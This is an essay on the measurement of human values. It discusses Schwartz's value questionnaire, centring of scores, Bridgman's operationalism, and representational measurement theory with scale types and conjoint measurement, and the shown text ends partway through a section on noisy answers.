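# Turning values into measurable dimensions: when does a score reflect what a value means?

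## From a value to a score

Value measurement assigns numbers to values, such as fairness, well-being, benevolence or safety, so that people can use the numbers to compare and rank things. Survey researchers use it to learn what matters to whole populations. Doctors use it to judge whether a treatment has improved a patient's quality of life, and rating bodies use it to compare hospitals. Software engineers use it too. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reviews 51 proposals for translating values such as privacy and social justice into things that developers can build, test and measure. All these groups start from a word with a rich everyday meaning and end with a number that somebody uses to make a decision.

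The construct is the attribute that researchers want to measure. They cannot observe it directly, so they compute a score from indicators, which are observable items, answers or events. Operationalisation is the choice of indicators and of the rule that combines them. A proxy is a single observable quantity that takes the place of the construct. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) gives the example of a well-known index of hospital quality. Part of the construct is how well staff care for patients, which is difficult to measure directly, so the index relies on a survey of specialist physicians about each hospital's reputation. Reputation is the proxy, and the physicians' answers are the indicators. If a hospital's care gets worse, it could keep its good score until the physicians hear about the decline.

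### Three stages, and what can go missing in each

Bradburn and colleagues divide measurement into three stages. Characterisation means deciding what the concept includes and excludes. Representation means choosing a form for the results that suits the concept, such as a set of categories, a ranking, a numerical scale or a table. Procedures are the rules for producing a result in a particular case, such as which questions to ask, whom to ask, and how to turn the answers into a figure. The stages have to fit one another. For example, counting obese people is a sensible procedure if obesity is a yes-or-no category, but if obesity is a matter of degree, the count leaves out how obese each person is.

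Characterisation is especially hard for values. Some concepts, like age or the death rate, have clear boundaries. Others cover many loosely connected features, often with no common core. Bradburn and colleagues call these *Ballung* concepts, borrowing a word from the philosopher Otto Neurath that comes from the German term for a congested urban area with ill-defined edges. Welfare, poverty and health tend to be concepts of this kind. A precise definition is likely to leave out part of such a concept, and different researchers leave out different parts. For example, "quality of life" may consist mostly of pain relief in a trial of a pain treatment, but mostly of mobility or clear thinking in a trial for a neurological disease. Both trials can report a better quality of life, but nobody can compare the two improvements.

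At the representation stage, a table of separate indicators preserves the variety of the concept but often yields no ranking, because one country does better on some indicators and worse on others. Bradburn and colleagues argue that there is then no fact about which country's population is healthier. Combining the indicators into a single index produces a ranking, but it depends heavily on the weights. The Hamilton scale for depression, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 52, gives up to four points for suicidality, up to four for fidgeting and up to six for insomnia. A drug that only helped patients sleep and sit still could therefore improve their scores, and a sedative might do the same. An index can also hide which component changed. In a large trial of strict blood-sugar control in diabetes, a combined measure of bad outcomes fell by 12%. Most of that fall came from fewer referrals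 for laser eye treatment, and little came from fewer heart attacks and strokes, the outcomes patients fear most.

Researchers who measure something assume that what they observe varies with what they want to know. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands evenly as it warms. There is no comparable law for feelings and values. When one person ticks "like me", the researcher records a 5 but cannot directly check that the next person uses the words in the same way.

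### Schwartz's ten values

A value model represents values as a set of dimensions and gives rules for scoring them. One of the best known is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of social interaction and the needs of groups for survival and welfare. The table gives the goal behind each value and its number of items in his 40-item questionnaire.

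| Value | Goal | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 3 |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 3 |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | 4 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | 6 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in regular contact | 4 |
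| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 4 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms | 4 |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | 5 |

The order of the rows matters because the values form a circle in which security, at the bottom of the table, lies next to power, at the top. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so a person can usually seek success and power through the same actions. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. Schwartz sums up the circle with two axes. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). The other runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements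 of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Samples from 67 nations provide evidence for this arrangement. Researchers in 18 countries also added items for values they thought the list might lack, and the new items correlated with the ten existing values as Schwartz expected. He grants that no test can settle whether the list is complete.

The construct already differs from the everyday word. Schwartz's benevolence covers concern for people one meets often, while concern for strangers belongs to universalism. Someone who gives generously to distant famine relief but neglects old friends could score low on benevolence. The number of values is also partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the values blend into one another around the circle, and researchers may divide it into as many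 parts as they find useful. A refined version has 19 values, with benevolence split into caring and dependability. Other models divide values differently. Shahin and colleagues list six well-known models, including a scheme of four cultural dimensions and a list of nine values, and find no universal agreement on how many human values there are or how to model them.

### Forty portraits and six answers

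*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) sets out the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40 short portraits of people, in versions for men and for women. Each portrait describes what matters to someone, and the respondent answers the question "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six answers. "Very much like me" counts as 6 and "not like me at all" as 1. The raw score for benevolence is the mean of the answers to four portraits, which describe a person who wants to help those around him, one who is loyal to his friends, one who responds to the needs of others and supports people he knows, and one who forgives those who have wronged him.

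Schwartz chose portraits because respondents with little schooling had trouble with an earlier questionnaire of his, which asks people to rate abstract terms such as "social justice". His team simplified the wording of the portraits until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Most portraits have two sentences, one about what is important to the person and one about what the person likes or wants. When Schwartz proposed a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, a cross-national survey that has run every two years since 2002, the survey's coordinating team objected that the two sentences could be two questions in one. A respondent might want an exciting life but dislike taking risks, and would then not know which sentence to answer. Schwartz replied that single sentences had not made the portraits feel like real people to respondents, and that a second sentence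 narrows the range of meanings people read into the first. The team's view seems to have prevailed, since Schwartz's own revised questionnaire uses one sentence per portrait, partly to avoid double questions, and the survey's new 20-item scale, described in *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes* (2025), usually does the same.

A second weakness is that the survey can fail to separate neighbouring values. GESIS, a German social science institute, fitted a statistical model to the 2012 answers that infers a latent variable for each value, representing the construct behind the answers. In Germany, the latent variables for power and achievement correlated at .98, where 1 would mean that they were indistinguishable. Schwartz's theory predicts some overlap between neighbouring values, but separate German scores for power and achievement from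 that round measure nearly the same thing.

### Centring: priorities and amounts

Some respondents find that almost every portrait resembles them, and others find that hardly any does. Suppose that person A answers "very much like me" to all four benevolence portraits, for a raw score of 6. A is nearly as enthusiastic about the rest, and A's mean over all 40 items is 5.5. Person B averages 4 on the benevolence portraits and only 2.5 over the whole questionnaire. Centring subtracts a person's mean over all items from that person's mean for each value:

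- Person A: 6 − 5.5 = 0.5
- Person B: 4 − 2.5 = 1.5

B has the lower raw score and the higher priority. Benevolence stands well above B's other values and only just above A's.

Schwartz considers this kind of correction critical when researchers compare people or groups. He thinks that people's overall means differ because they use the answer scale differently, and that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure how much each value matters relative to the rest. GESIS gives similar advice, but recommends raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another. It also warns users to reverse the survey's raw answers first, because 1 means "very much like me" and higher numbers mean less like me.

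Centred scores show a person's priorities among values, not how much the person cares about each one, so we can't infer from B's 1.5 that B cares more about friends than A does. A person C, with a benevolence score of 3 and an overall mean of 2.5, would get the same 0.5 as A, although C found the benevolence portraits only "a little like me". Centring also makes each score depend on the answers about other values. If B's answers on power went up and nothing else changed, B's centred score for benevolence would go down. The number of items for each value also affects the scores, since universalism, with six items, counts for twice as much in the overall mean as power, with three.

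Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, doubt that researchers should routinely remove the overall mean, because a person with a high mean may really be more guided by values in general. In survey data from 54,673 people in 29 European countries, the overall mean correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life. Benevolence correlated with sense of direction at .19 when scores were raw, but at only .04 when they were centred. Centring made little difference to the correlation between religiousness and tradition, which was .33 with raw scores and .30 with centred ones. These figures do not quite prove that a high mean reflects stronger values, because people who favour the high end of any answer scale would produce some of the same correlations. They do show that centring can make a finding appear or vanish, so a researcher has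 to decide beforehand whether the question concerns priorities or levels.

### Ranking instead of rating

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach had avoided the problem differently. His 1973 Value Survey contains two lists of 18 values. The first holds goals in life, such as equality and a world at peace, and the second holds ways of behaving, such as honesty and politeness. Respondents rank each list in order of importance. Everyone uses the same ranks from 1 to 18, so nobody can rate everything highly, and A's general enthusiasm would not affect the scores. But ranks don't show whether the first value is barely ahead of the second or far ahead of it. A person who cares deeply about all 18 values also gets the same scores as someone who cares about none of them but ranks them in the same order.

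Researchers have tried several times to reduce Rokeach's 36 values to a few underlying factors, without consistent success. Schwartz attributes some of the survey's limits to Rokeach's choice of items, which no theory guided and which left out important content such as tradition and power. Schwartz instead began with a theory of how values relate and wrote items to fit it. This gives his ten scores a structure that other researchers can test, but it also means the theory has shaped what respondents can express.

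### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. It has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct. Schwartz's power value shows how the two can differ. When students answered the questionnaire twice, their power scores were fairly steady, correlating at .84 over two weeks in Israel and at .77 over six weeks in Germany. The power items were much less consistent with one another. Alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, normally runs from 0 to 1, and it was only .50 for power in an Israeli student sample.

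Agreement between the power items is low because one concerns being rich and another concerns being in charge, and many people want one without the other. A researcher could probably raise the agreement by dropping the item on being in charge and asking about money twice. The new score would be more reliable but a worse measure of power, because it would no longer capture the wish to be in charge. When the survey's coordinating team complained of low reliability, Schwartz defended his choice of items by arguing that more uniform ones would raise reliability but reduce breadth. His defence is sound, but breadth alone does not make a score valid.

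### Five views and four questions

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about when a score such as B's 1.5 means anything. Operationalists hold that the procedure defines what it measures, so benevolence is whatever the questionnaire measures. Representational theorists require the relations among the numbers to match relations among the people or things measured. Many specialists in psychological testing call a score valid when evidence supports how its users interpret it. Advocates of participation want the people a measure affects to help define it. Critics of scoring argue that putting a number on a value changes or loses what matters about it.

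They differ in practice on four questions. Does a utility number, which economists use to represent a person's preferences, show how good that person's life is? Does the same score mean the same thing for different people, and for language models, the AI systems that produce text? Do value scores predict what people and AI systems do? When a proxy fails, what went wrong?

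## The view that the procedure defines what is measured

If operationalists are right, Schwartz's questionnaire cannot mismeasure benevolence, because the questionnaire defines what benevolence means. Operationalism began as a response to real problems in physics, though it can sound like a way of dodging the question of whether a score reflects what a value means.

Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. The known gauges failed at these pressures, so each time he broke his own record he needed a new way to measure the pressure. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, tells this story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), and is not surprised that Bridgman worried about concepts that nobody could measure.

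### Bridgman's rule

*The Logic of Modern Physics* (Bridgman, 1927) takes length as its main example. To find the length of a house lot, a person lays a measuring rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times the rod is laid down. Bridgman held that there is nothing more to length than these operations. He wrote that, in general, a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

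Bridgman applied the same test to time. Isaac Newton had described an absolute time that flows evenly whatever else happens. Bridgman answered that every way of telling the time is relative to something, so nobody could find the absolute time of an event. He concluded that the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning, which is a stronger objection than saying that absolute time does not exist.

Einstein's theory of relativity made this attitude attractive. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, regardless of the observer. Einstein asked how an observer would find out. By his procedure, two distant events are simultaneous if light from both reaches the point midway between them at the same moment. Observers who are moving relative to one another can each follow this procedure correctly and get different answers. Bridgman thought that physicists could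 have avoided the shock if they had asked beforehand how people judge distant events to be simultaneous, because they would have seen that the answer might depend on the observer.

Under Bridgman's rule, two procedures define two concepts, which strictly need two names. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by sighting on distant points, measuring the angles and calculating the distances, on the assumption that light travels in straight lines. Length measured this way is a different concept from length measured with a rod. Bridgman allowed people to use one word for both because nobody had found a difference between the results, but he regarded this as only a practical excuse. His rule also implies that a concept has no meaning until a procedure for measuring it exists.

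### How psychologists took it up

Operationalism changed psychology more than any other field. Behaviourists wanted to study what others could observe rather than reports of inner experience, and Bridgman's rule seemed to justify this. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. His student S. S. Stevens, who later drew up a famous classification of measurement scales, declared that, for scientific purposes, experiencing something means responding to it differently from other things, because other people can record responses.

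Bridgman disliked the result. Chang explains that the behaviourists valued operations because they were public, while Bridgman trusted only operations that he had performed and checked himself. By 1936 he was saying privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens. The psychologist Sigmund Koch (1993) argues that his colleagues based their reading of Bridgman on little more than one slogan, quoted without the rest of its paragraph. Not all behaviourists accepted the slogan. B. F. Skinner wrote in an essay in *Cumulative Record* that nobody could take it literally and that nobody had found a satisfactory replacement.

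### What it gives a value model

This view appeals to people who score values because it removes the need to show that a score matches its meaning. If a researcher defines benevolence as the average answer to Schwartz's four portraits, the score and the meaning are the same thing. Anyone with the questionnaire can repeat the procedure, and researchers have to say exactly what they did. In the earlier example, centring reversed the order of persons A and B, so somebody seemed to have to decide which of them was more benevolent. A strict operationalist would avoid that decision by giving raw benevolence and centred benevolence two names and saying that A has more of one and B more of the other.

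The same habit helps prevent careless comparisons. A researcher who tracks benevolence across the European Social Survey's switch to shorter portraits assumes that the old and new versions measure the same thing. Bridgman would have treated them as two concepts and let them share a name only after someone had shown that they give matching results.

Researchers can have most of these benefits without accepting operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that people need a fixed way of applying a concept to use it consistently, and that fixing one does not commit them to operationalism.

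The procedure is also less repeatable than it looks, because a survey depends on a respondent's private judgement of how much a portrait resembles her, which a second researcher cannot repeat. Chang reports the physicist Henry Margenau's objection that operationalism excludes too much if only laboratory procedures count as operations, and almost nothing if mental steps count as well. This dilemma applies to questionnaires about values because they consist mostly of mental steps.

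### Value words as technical terms

A more modest defence grants that "well-being" means more in daily life than any questionnaire covers, but holds that scientists may still use the word in their own sense. Physicists did this with "mass". Newton's concept may not be what most people mean by the word, but this doesn't matter if it helps physicists explain things. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian list this as one of three strategies for handling thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. A scientist who follows it drops the evaluation and judges the term by its scientific usefulness. Alexandrova and Fabian know of no well-being researcher who openly says that it doesn't matter whether life satisfaction is really well-being, but they say researchers commonly defend a definition because it fits their measurement tools or earlier definitions, without arguing that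 it captures what is good for people.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961), in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, supplied a principle that could justify this practice. He was answering critics who thought that social scientists cannot avoid value judgements. One of them, Leo Strauss, had argued that a factual description of a concentration camp that never mentioned cruelty would be a bitter satire. Nagel replied that the term "value judgement" covers two different acts. An investigator who compares an animal's red cell count with the normal number and concludes that the animal is anaemic makes a characterising judgement, an estimate of how far the animal fits a standard. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable, she makes an appraising judgement. She must judge that the animal is anaemic before she can deplore its anaemia, but she can make that first judgement without a view on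 whether anaemia is bad.

Nagel's distinction seems to suit well-being research. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. She calls this a mixed claim because it is empirical, but researchers define well-being partly by a judgement of what is good for people. A follower of Nagel could restate it without the value judgement, as the claim that people with long commutes report less satisfaction with their lives. A researcher can report this without thinking that life satisfaction is good or that governments should shorten commutes. Readers who think that well-being consists in something else can also accept the finding.

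Nagel admitted that words like "cruel" and "mercenary" normally carry disapproval, and that separating the description from the disapproval can be difficult and inconvenient. He thought these were practical problems that physicists had too. A physicist who calls a pump inefficient both describes it and expresses disapproval, but nobody concludes that physics cannot be neutral.

His argument works for anaemia because, as he says, a characterising judgement applies a standard that is commonly recognised and more or less clear. Well-being has no such standard. Alexandrova finds three conceptions of it in psychology: a favourable balance of emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of achievement. A man might be cheerful and satisfied with his life but have no close relationships and have given up on everything he once wanted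 to do. He does well on the first two conceptions and badly on the third. A researcher who calls one of them "well-being" seems to have taken a side on what is good for him, even if she never says so. She can stay neutral by writing "life satisfaction" throughout, and she probably should, but then she has dropped the value word without turning it into a technical term.

### Scales that cannot disagree or be mistaken

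Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two towns. Sixty of the applicants from the first town would repay, and 40 from the second, and the bank lends to exactly those people. One fairness scale compares the two towns' overall approval rates and shows a gap of 20 percentage points. Another compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, and shows no gap. A resident of the second town calls the bank unfair, and the bank's manager calls it fair. By Bridgman's rule they do not disagree, because they are talking about different concepts, and both are right.

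This removes some confusion, since both people can now accept both numbers. But they still disagree about whether the bank should change its lending, and each was using "fair" to say what the bank ought to do. A strict operationalist cannot describe that disagreement as one about fairness, because it concerns a concept that neither scale fully captures. Bridgman's reason for keeping a single word doesn't apply here either, because the surveyor's results agreed with the measuring rod's as far as anyone could tell, whereas these two scales differ on the first case.

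Chang reports a related objection about physics from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who feared that scientists would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature and lose the simple, unified account of nature they were looking for. In value research the loss would be more immediate, because every revised questionnaire would measure something different, and studies using different instruments could not support or contradict each other.

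An operationalist also cannot say that a procedure itself is wrong, only that someone made an error in carrying it out, such as typing 5 for 2. Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the point that a method which defines its concept is automatically valid. If depression is whatever the Hamilton scale measures, a sedative that only helps a patient sleep and sit still has relieved his depression, however hopeless he still feels. But his doctor would reasonably conclude that the scale is wrong.

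The defence of technical terms is also harder to sustain when people outside research use a score. A minister who hears that a policy raised well-being by half a point will take this as a reason to continue the policy, even if a footnote gives a technical definition, because in ordinary English well-being is good for people. If the researchers had called their measure "the L-score", she would have asked why it mattered. They would then have had to argue that it tracks something worth having, which is the argument they hoped to avoid by using a technical definition.

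### Bridgman's retreat and Chang's version

Bridgman later softened his view. In 1938 he admitted that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and said that to know what he means by a term is to know the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one of those conditions. At a meeting in 1953 he said that he had created a Frankenstein, and that he had only wanted people to analyse science in terms of what scientists do. Chang points out that even the 1927 book contains a milder idea. Nobody can directly observe the stress inside a solid body, but several physically different procedures provide evidence about it, and Bridgman took this variety as a reason to call the stress real.

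Later psychologists used operational definitions more loosely, as provisional tools. In *Operationism in Psychology* (2025), the philosopher Uljana Feest treats linking a concept to a particular kind of experiment as a way to explore a subject that nobody yet understands. She told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that researchers first identified implicit memory as the type of memory that shows up in priming, where earlier exposure to something affects how people respond later. Researchers can start with a definition like this and revise it as they learn more.

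Chang goes further and asks how people can extend a concept to new conditions without turning it into a different concept. His example is Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century English potter, whose kilns were too hot for any existing thermometer. Wedgwood noticed that pieces of clay shrink at very high temperatures, and built a scale on the assumption that the shrinkage is proportional to the temperature. The scale began at red heat, which is above the boiling point of mercury, so he could not compare it directly with a mercury thermometer. Bridgman's rule implies that the scale defined a new concept. Wedgwood's readers wanted to know what his numbers meant in ordinary degrees, so he used the expansion of silver to connect the two scales. The conversion gave his air furnace a temperature of 21,877°F.

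The chemist John Daniell objected that the converted figures could not be right. They put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but chemists who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Daniell's argument relied on what people already knew about fires, fuel and metals, rather than on a better thermometer. On Chang's version of operationalism, a procedure can give a concept a firm basis in a new domain, but the concept also takes its meaning from everything else people do with it, so people can discover that the procedure is wrong.

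Chang's version suits value scores better than Bridgman's rule does. People expect someone they call "benevolent" to help a friend move house and to visit a sick one. If a new questionnaire gave its top scores to people whose friends had given up asking them for help, researchers would have good reason to doubt the questionnaire.

But Daniell could rely on wide agreement about heat, and people who argue about well-being often have no such agreement. Consider a tenant in a damp flat who expects little from life and rates her satisfaction at 8 out of 10. Someone who thinks well-being is contentment will say the score is accurate, and someone who thinks well-being includes decent living conditions will say the score is too high. Under Bridgman's original rule, they could not ask whether the score was mistaken. Under Chang's they can, but they will not agree on the answer until they agree on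 what well-being is.

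## The view that numbers must preserve relations among the things measured

The two people who disagreed about the tenant's 8 out of 10 could first have asked a narrower question, such as whether the tenant is twice as satisfied as a neighbour who answers 4. If another neighbour answers 6, they could also have asked whether the difference in satisfaction between 4 and 6 is as large as the difference between 6 and 8. These relations hold for the numbers, but they may not hold for the tenants' satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees.

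Representational theorists hold that arithmetic on scores is informative only if relations among the numbers match observable relations among the things scored. They have worked out when such a match is possible and how much arithmetic it supports.

### From rods to numbers

The statistician Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains the theory with a set of rigid rods. Lay two rods side by side with their left ends together, and see which one sticks out on the right. Write a ≽ b for "a is at least as long as b". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require two things of this relation before it counts as an order:

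- It is transitive: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.
- It is connected: for any two rods, a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both.

If a finite set of rods meets both conditions, somebody can give each rod a number φ(a) such that

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a ≽ b.

This is a simple representation theorem, which states what must be true of the things measured for numbers to represent them faithfully. Values can fail to meet these conditions. If a person ranks honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty, and loyalty above honesty, no numbers can represent these rankings, because honesty would need a higher number than itself.

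Rods can do more than stand in an order, since people can lay them end to end. Write a∘b for the rod that results from joining a and b. Numbers for length should then also satisfy

φ(a∘b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

For numbers to add when rods are joined, the rods must meet further conditions. The order of joining must not affect the total length. Joining the same rod to both sides of a comparison must not change the result, and two copies of a rod must be longer than one. Enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, must be longer than any other rod. Given these conditions and a technical one about very small rods, such numbers exist.

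A uniqueness theorem then states how much choice is left in assigning the numbers. If they only have to preserve an order, a great deal is left. The philosopher Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe for numbering a person's preferences one at a time. The first item gets any positive number. After that, an item she ranks above all those already numbered gets the highest number so far plus a half, an item she ranks below them all gets half the lowest number, and an item that falls between two others gets their average. If she ranks loyalty above ambition and ambition above honesty, a researcher who starts with honesty at 1 and takes loyalty next gets honesty 1, ambition 1.25 and loyalty 1.5. One who starts with loyalty at 1 and works downwards gets loyalty 1, ambition 0.5 and honesty 0.25. Both sets of numbers preserve her ranking, but ambition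 is halfway between the other two in the first set and twice as close to honesty as to loyalty in the second, so we can learn nothing about her from the spacing of the numbers.

Length and weight leave much less choice in assigning numbers. In a box of identical weights, any seven together must weigh seven times as much as one, so choosing a number for a single weight fixes the numbers for all the collections. Two correct scales can therefore differ only by a constant factor, as pounds and kilograms do.

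### Four kinds of scale

S. S. Stevens built his classification of scales on this difference in freedom. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness, and its 19 members never agreed. Norman Campbell, a physicist turned philosopher of physics, held that measurement required an operation like joining rods, which psychologists lacked. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. He distinguished them by their permissible transformations, the changes to the numbers that preserve all the information in a scale.

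| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Permissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also their order | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
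| Ratio | Also which ratios are equal | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length in metres |

Each row keeps the relations in the row above and adds another, so fewer transformations are allowed. If only sameness matters, we can swap the numbers around. If order matters too, we can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, as long as the higher number stays higher. To keep equal differences equal, we have to stretch every part by the same factor, so we can only multiply by a constant and shift the zero. If ratios matter too, the zero must stay fixed.

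In his later work, Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement. Luce and Suppes, who came after him, agree with Campbell that the rule should rest on relations that researchers have tested, but unlike Campbell they accept relations other than joining things end to end.

Hand calls a statement empirically meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the scale. "Today is warmer than yesterday" is meaningful because switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit never changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" can be true in one and false in the other, so it is meaningless in a technical sense: readers can understand it, but its truth depends on which scale is chosen.

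The definition applies to statements, not to statistics such as the mean. When a carpenter switches from inches to centimetres, the mean length of a pile of planks changes, which is fine, but whether that mean is greater than another pile's should not change.

### An average that depends on the coding

Suppose two groups of two people each rate how important benevolence is to them on a five-point scale. Group A's members answer 3 and 3, and group B's answer 1 and 4. Group A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5.

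If the answers show only order, any increasing recoding is as good as the original. If 1, 3 and 4 are recoded as 1, 3 and 10, group A's mean is still 3, but group B's becomes (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, so B now leads even though nobody has changed an answer. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) sets out the general result that comparing two arithmetic means is meaningless on an ordinal scale.

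Some comparisons of means hold under every increasing recoding. If group A had answered 3 and 4 and group B 1 and 3, A would always have the higher mean, because A's lower answer equals B's higher one and A's other answer is higher than both. Hand notes that a comparison of means can hold under all recodings only if one group does at least as well as the other at every cut-off on the scale, which statisticians call stochastic dominance. A researcher can check this by comparing, for each possible answer, the share of each group that answered that high or higher.

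Schwartz's scores are averages, and centring subtracts another average from them. In the earlier example, centring put a sparing respondent ahead of a more enthusiastic one by 1.5 to 0.5. Suppose that half of the enthusiast's 40 answers were 5 and half, including all four on benevolence, were 6, and that the sparing respondent never chose 6. Recoding "very much like me" from 6 to 10 raises the enthusiast's centred score to 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and leaves the other respondent's at 1.5. The conclusion that benevolence ranks higher among the sparing respondent's values than among the enthusiast's therefore depends on the step from "like me" to "very much like me" not being much bigger than the others.

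Weighted sums have the same weakness. Suppose a charity scores job applicants by doubling their rating for honesty and adding their rating for kindness. An applicant rated 3 on both gets 9, and one rated 1 for honesty and 4 for kindness gets 6. If we recode 4 as 10, the second applicant gets 12 and is hired instead. Choosing the weights carefully can't fix this, because the weights multiply numbers whose spacing is arbitrary. Even with equal spacing, moving kindness from a five-point to a hundred-point scale would make it far outweigh honesty unless somebody adjusted the weights.

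### Michell's demand

These problems would disappear if benevolence were a quantity like length and equal steps in the ratings matched equal differences in it. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that his colleagues must find out whether such attributes are quantities. Like nineteenth-century physicists, he understands measurement as estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. *Educational assessment without numbers* quotes his argument that only attributes with quantitative structure have such ratios, so psychologists should test for that structure before applying statistical models that assume it. They almost never do, so he described psychometrics as "built upon a myth".

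Michell is not a representational theorist. Hand explains that Michell thinks the attribute itself has to be additive, whether or not people can add the objects that have it. Combining two cups of water at 30 degrees gives water at 30 degrees, not 60, but physicists have other evidence that temperature is a quantity. Michell therefore treats the claim that benevolence is a quantity as an ordinary scientific hypothesis that could be false.

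His later work is harsher. In a passage quoted in *Causal Rasch models*, he writes that if psychological attributes are heterogeneous orders, psychometrics would be "destined to join astrology, alchemy and phrenology". In a heterogeneous order, the steps differ in kind. Suppose one person would lend a friend an umbrella, another would sit up all night with a sick friend, and a third would give a friend a kidney. They may well be in order of benevolence, but it's hard to see what would make the step from the umbrella to the sleepless night equal to, or half of, the step from the sleepless night to the kidney.

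### Testing for a quantity with nothing but order

Psychologists cannot lay one person's benevolence end to end with another's, but conjoint measurement offers a possible way to meet Michell's demand. This method, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, can reveal additive structure in data that contain only an order. It needs an outcome that depends on two factors. For example, a person's willingness to help may depend on how close she is to the person in need and on how great the need is.

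Suppose that a respondent ranks nine situations by how willing she would be to help, from 1 (least) to 9 (most).

| | Small need | Serious need | Desperate need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Colleague | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Friend | 4 | 8 | 9 |

If closeness and need are quantities that add up to willingness, two conditions must hold. One is independence, also called single cancellation. She must rank the three people in the same order at every level of need, and rank the needs in the same order for every person. Her table meets this condition because the numbers rise along every row and down every column.

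Double cancellation is stricter. She is more willing to help a colleague with a small need (3) than a stranger with a serious one (2), so moving from stranger to colleague adds more to her willingness than moving from small to serious need. She is also more willing to help a friend with a serious need (8) than a colleague with a desperate one (7), so moving from colleague to friend adds more than moving from serious to desperate. Together, these mean that moving from stranger to friend must add more than moving from small to desperate need. She should therefore be more willing to help a friend with a small need than a stranger with a desperate one, but she ranks helping the friend lower (4) than helping the stranger (5).

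In symbols, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ stand for the contributions of stranger, colleague and friend, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ for those of small, serious and desperate need. Her ranking requires

- a₂ + x₁ > a₁ + x₂
- a₃ + x₂ > a₂ + x₃

Adding the two lines and cancelling a₂ and x₂ from both sides gives a₃ + x₁ > a₁ + x₃. She ranked those two situations the other way, so no numbers for closeness and need can have sums that match her ranking. Giving the ranks different numbers cannot help, because the argument used only their order. Perhaps a stranger's desperate need moves her in a way that can't be captured by adding an amount for closeness to an amount for need.

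If she had ranked just those two situations the other way, additive numbers would exist. Scores of 0 for the stranger, 5 for the colleague and 8 for the friend, and of 0, 4 and 6 for the three needs, would reproduce the whole ranking. Many other sets would too. But Luce and Suppes explain that if the levels of closeness and need are fine enough and some further conditions hold, the numbers are fixed except for their zero points and a common unit. Both factors then have interval scales, although the respondent only said which of two situations ranked higher.

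The method has had little influence on everyday research. *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology* (Heene, 2013) finds decades of mathematical progress and heated debate but "very little transfer to mainstream psychological science". *What are we really measuring?* similarly describes Michell's criticism as "largely ignored rather than refuted".

### Real answers are noisy

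Psychologists have a reason other than indifference for neglecting these conditions, which are exact and therefore hard to test with people's inexact answers. The respondent who violated double cancellation did so by a single place in her ranking, and she might have answered differently the next day.

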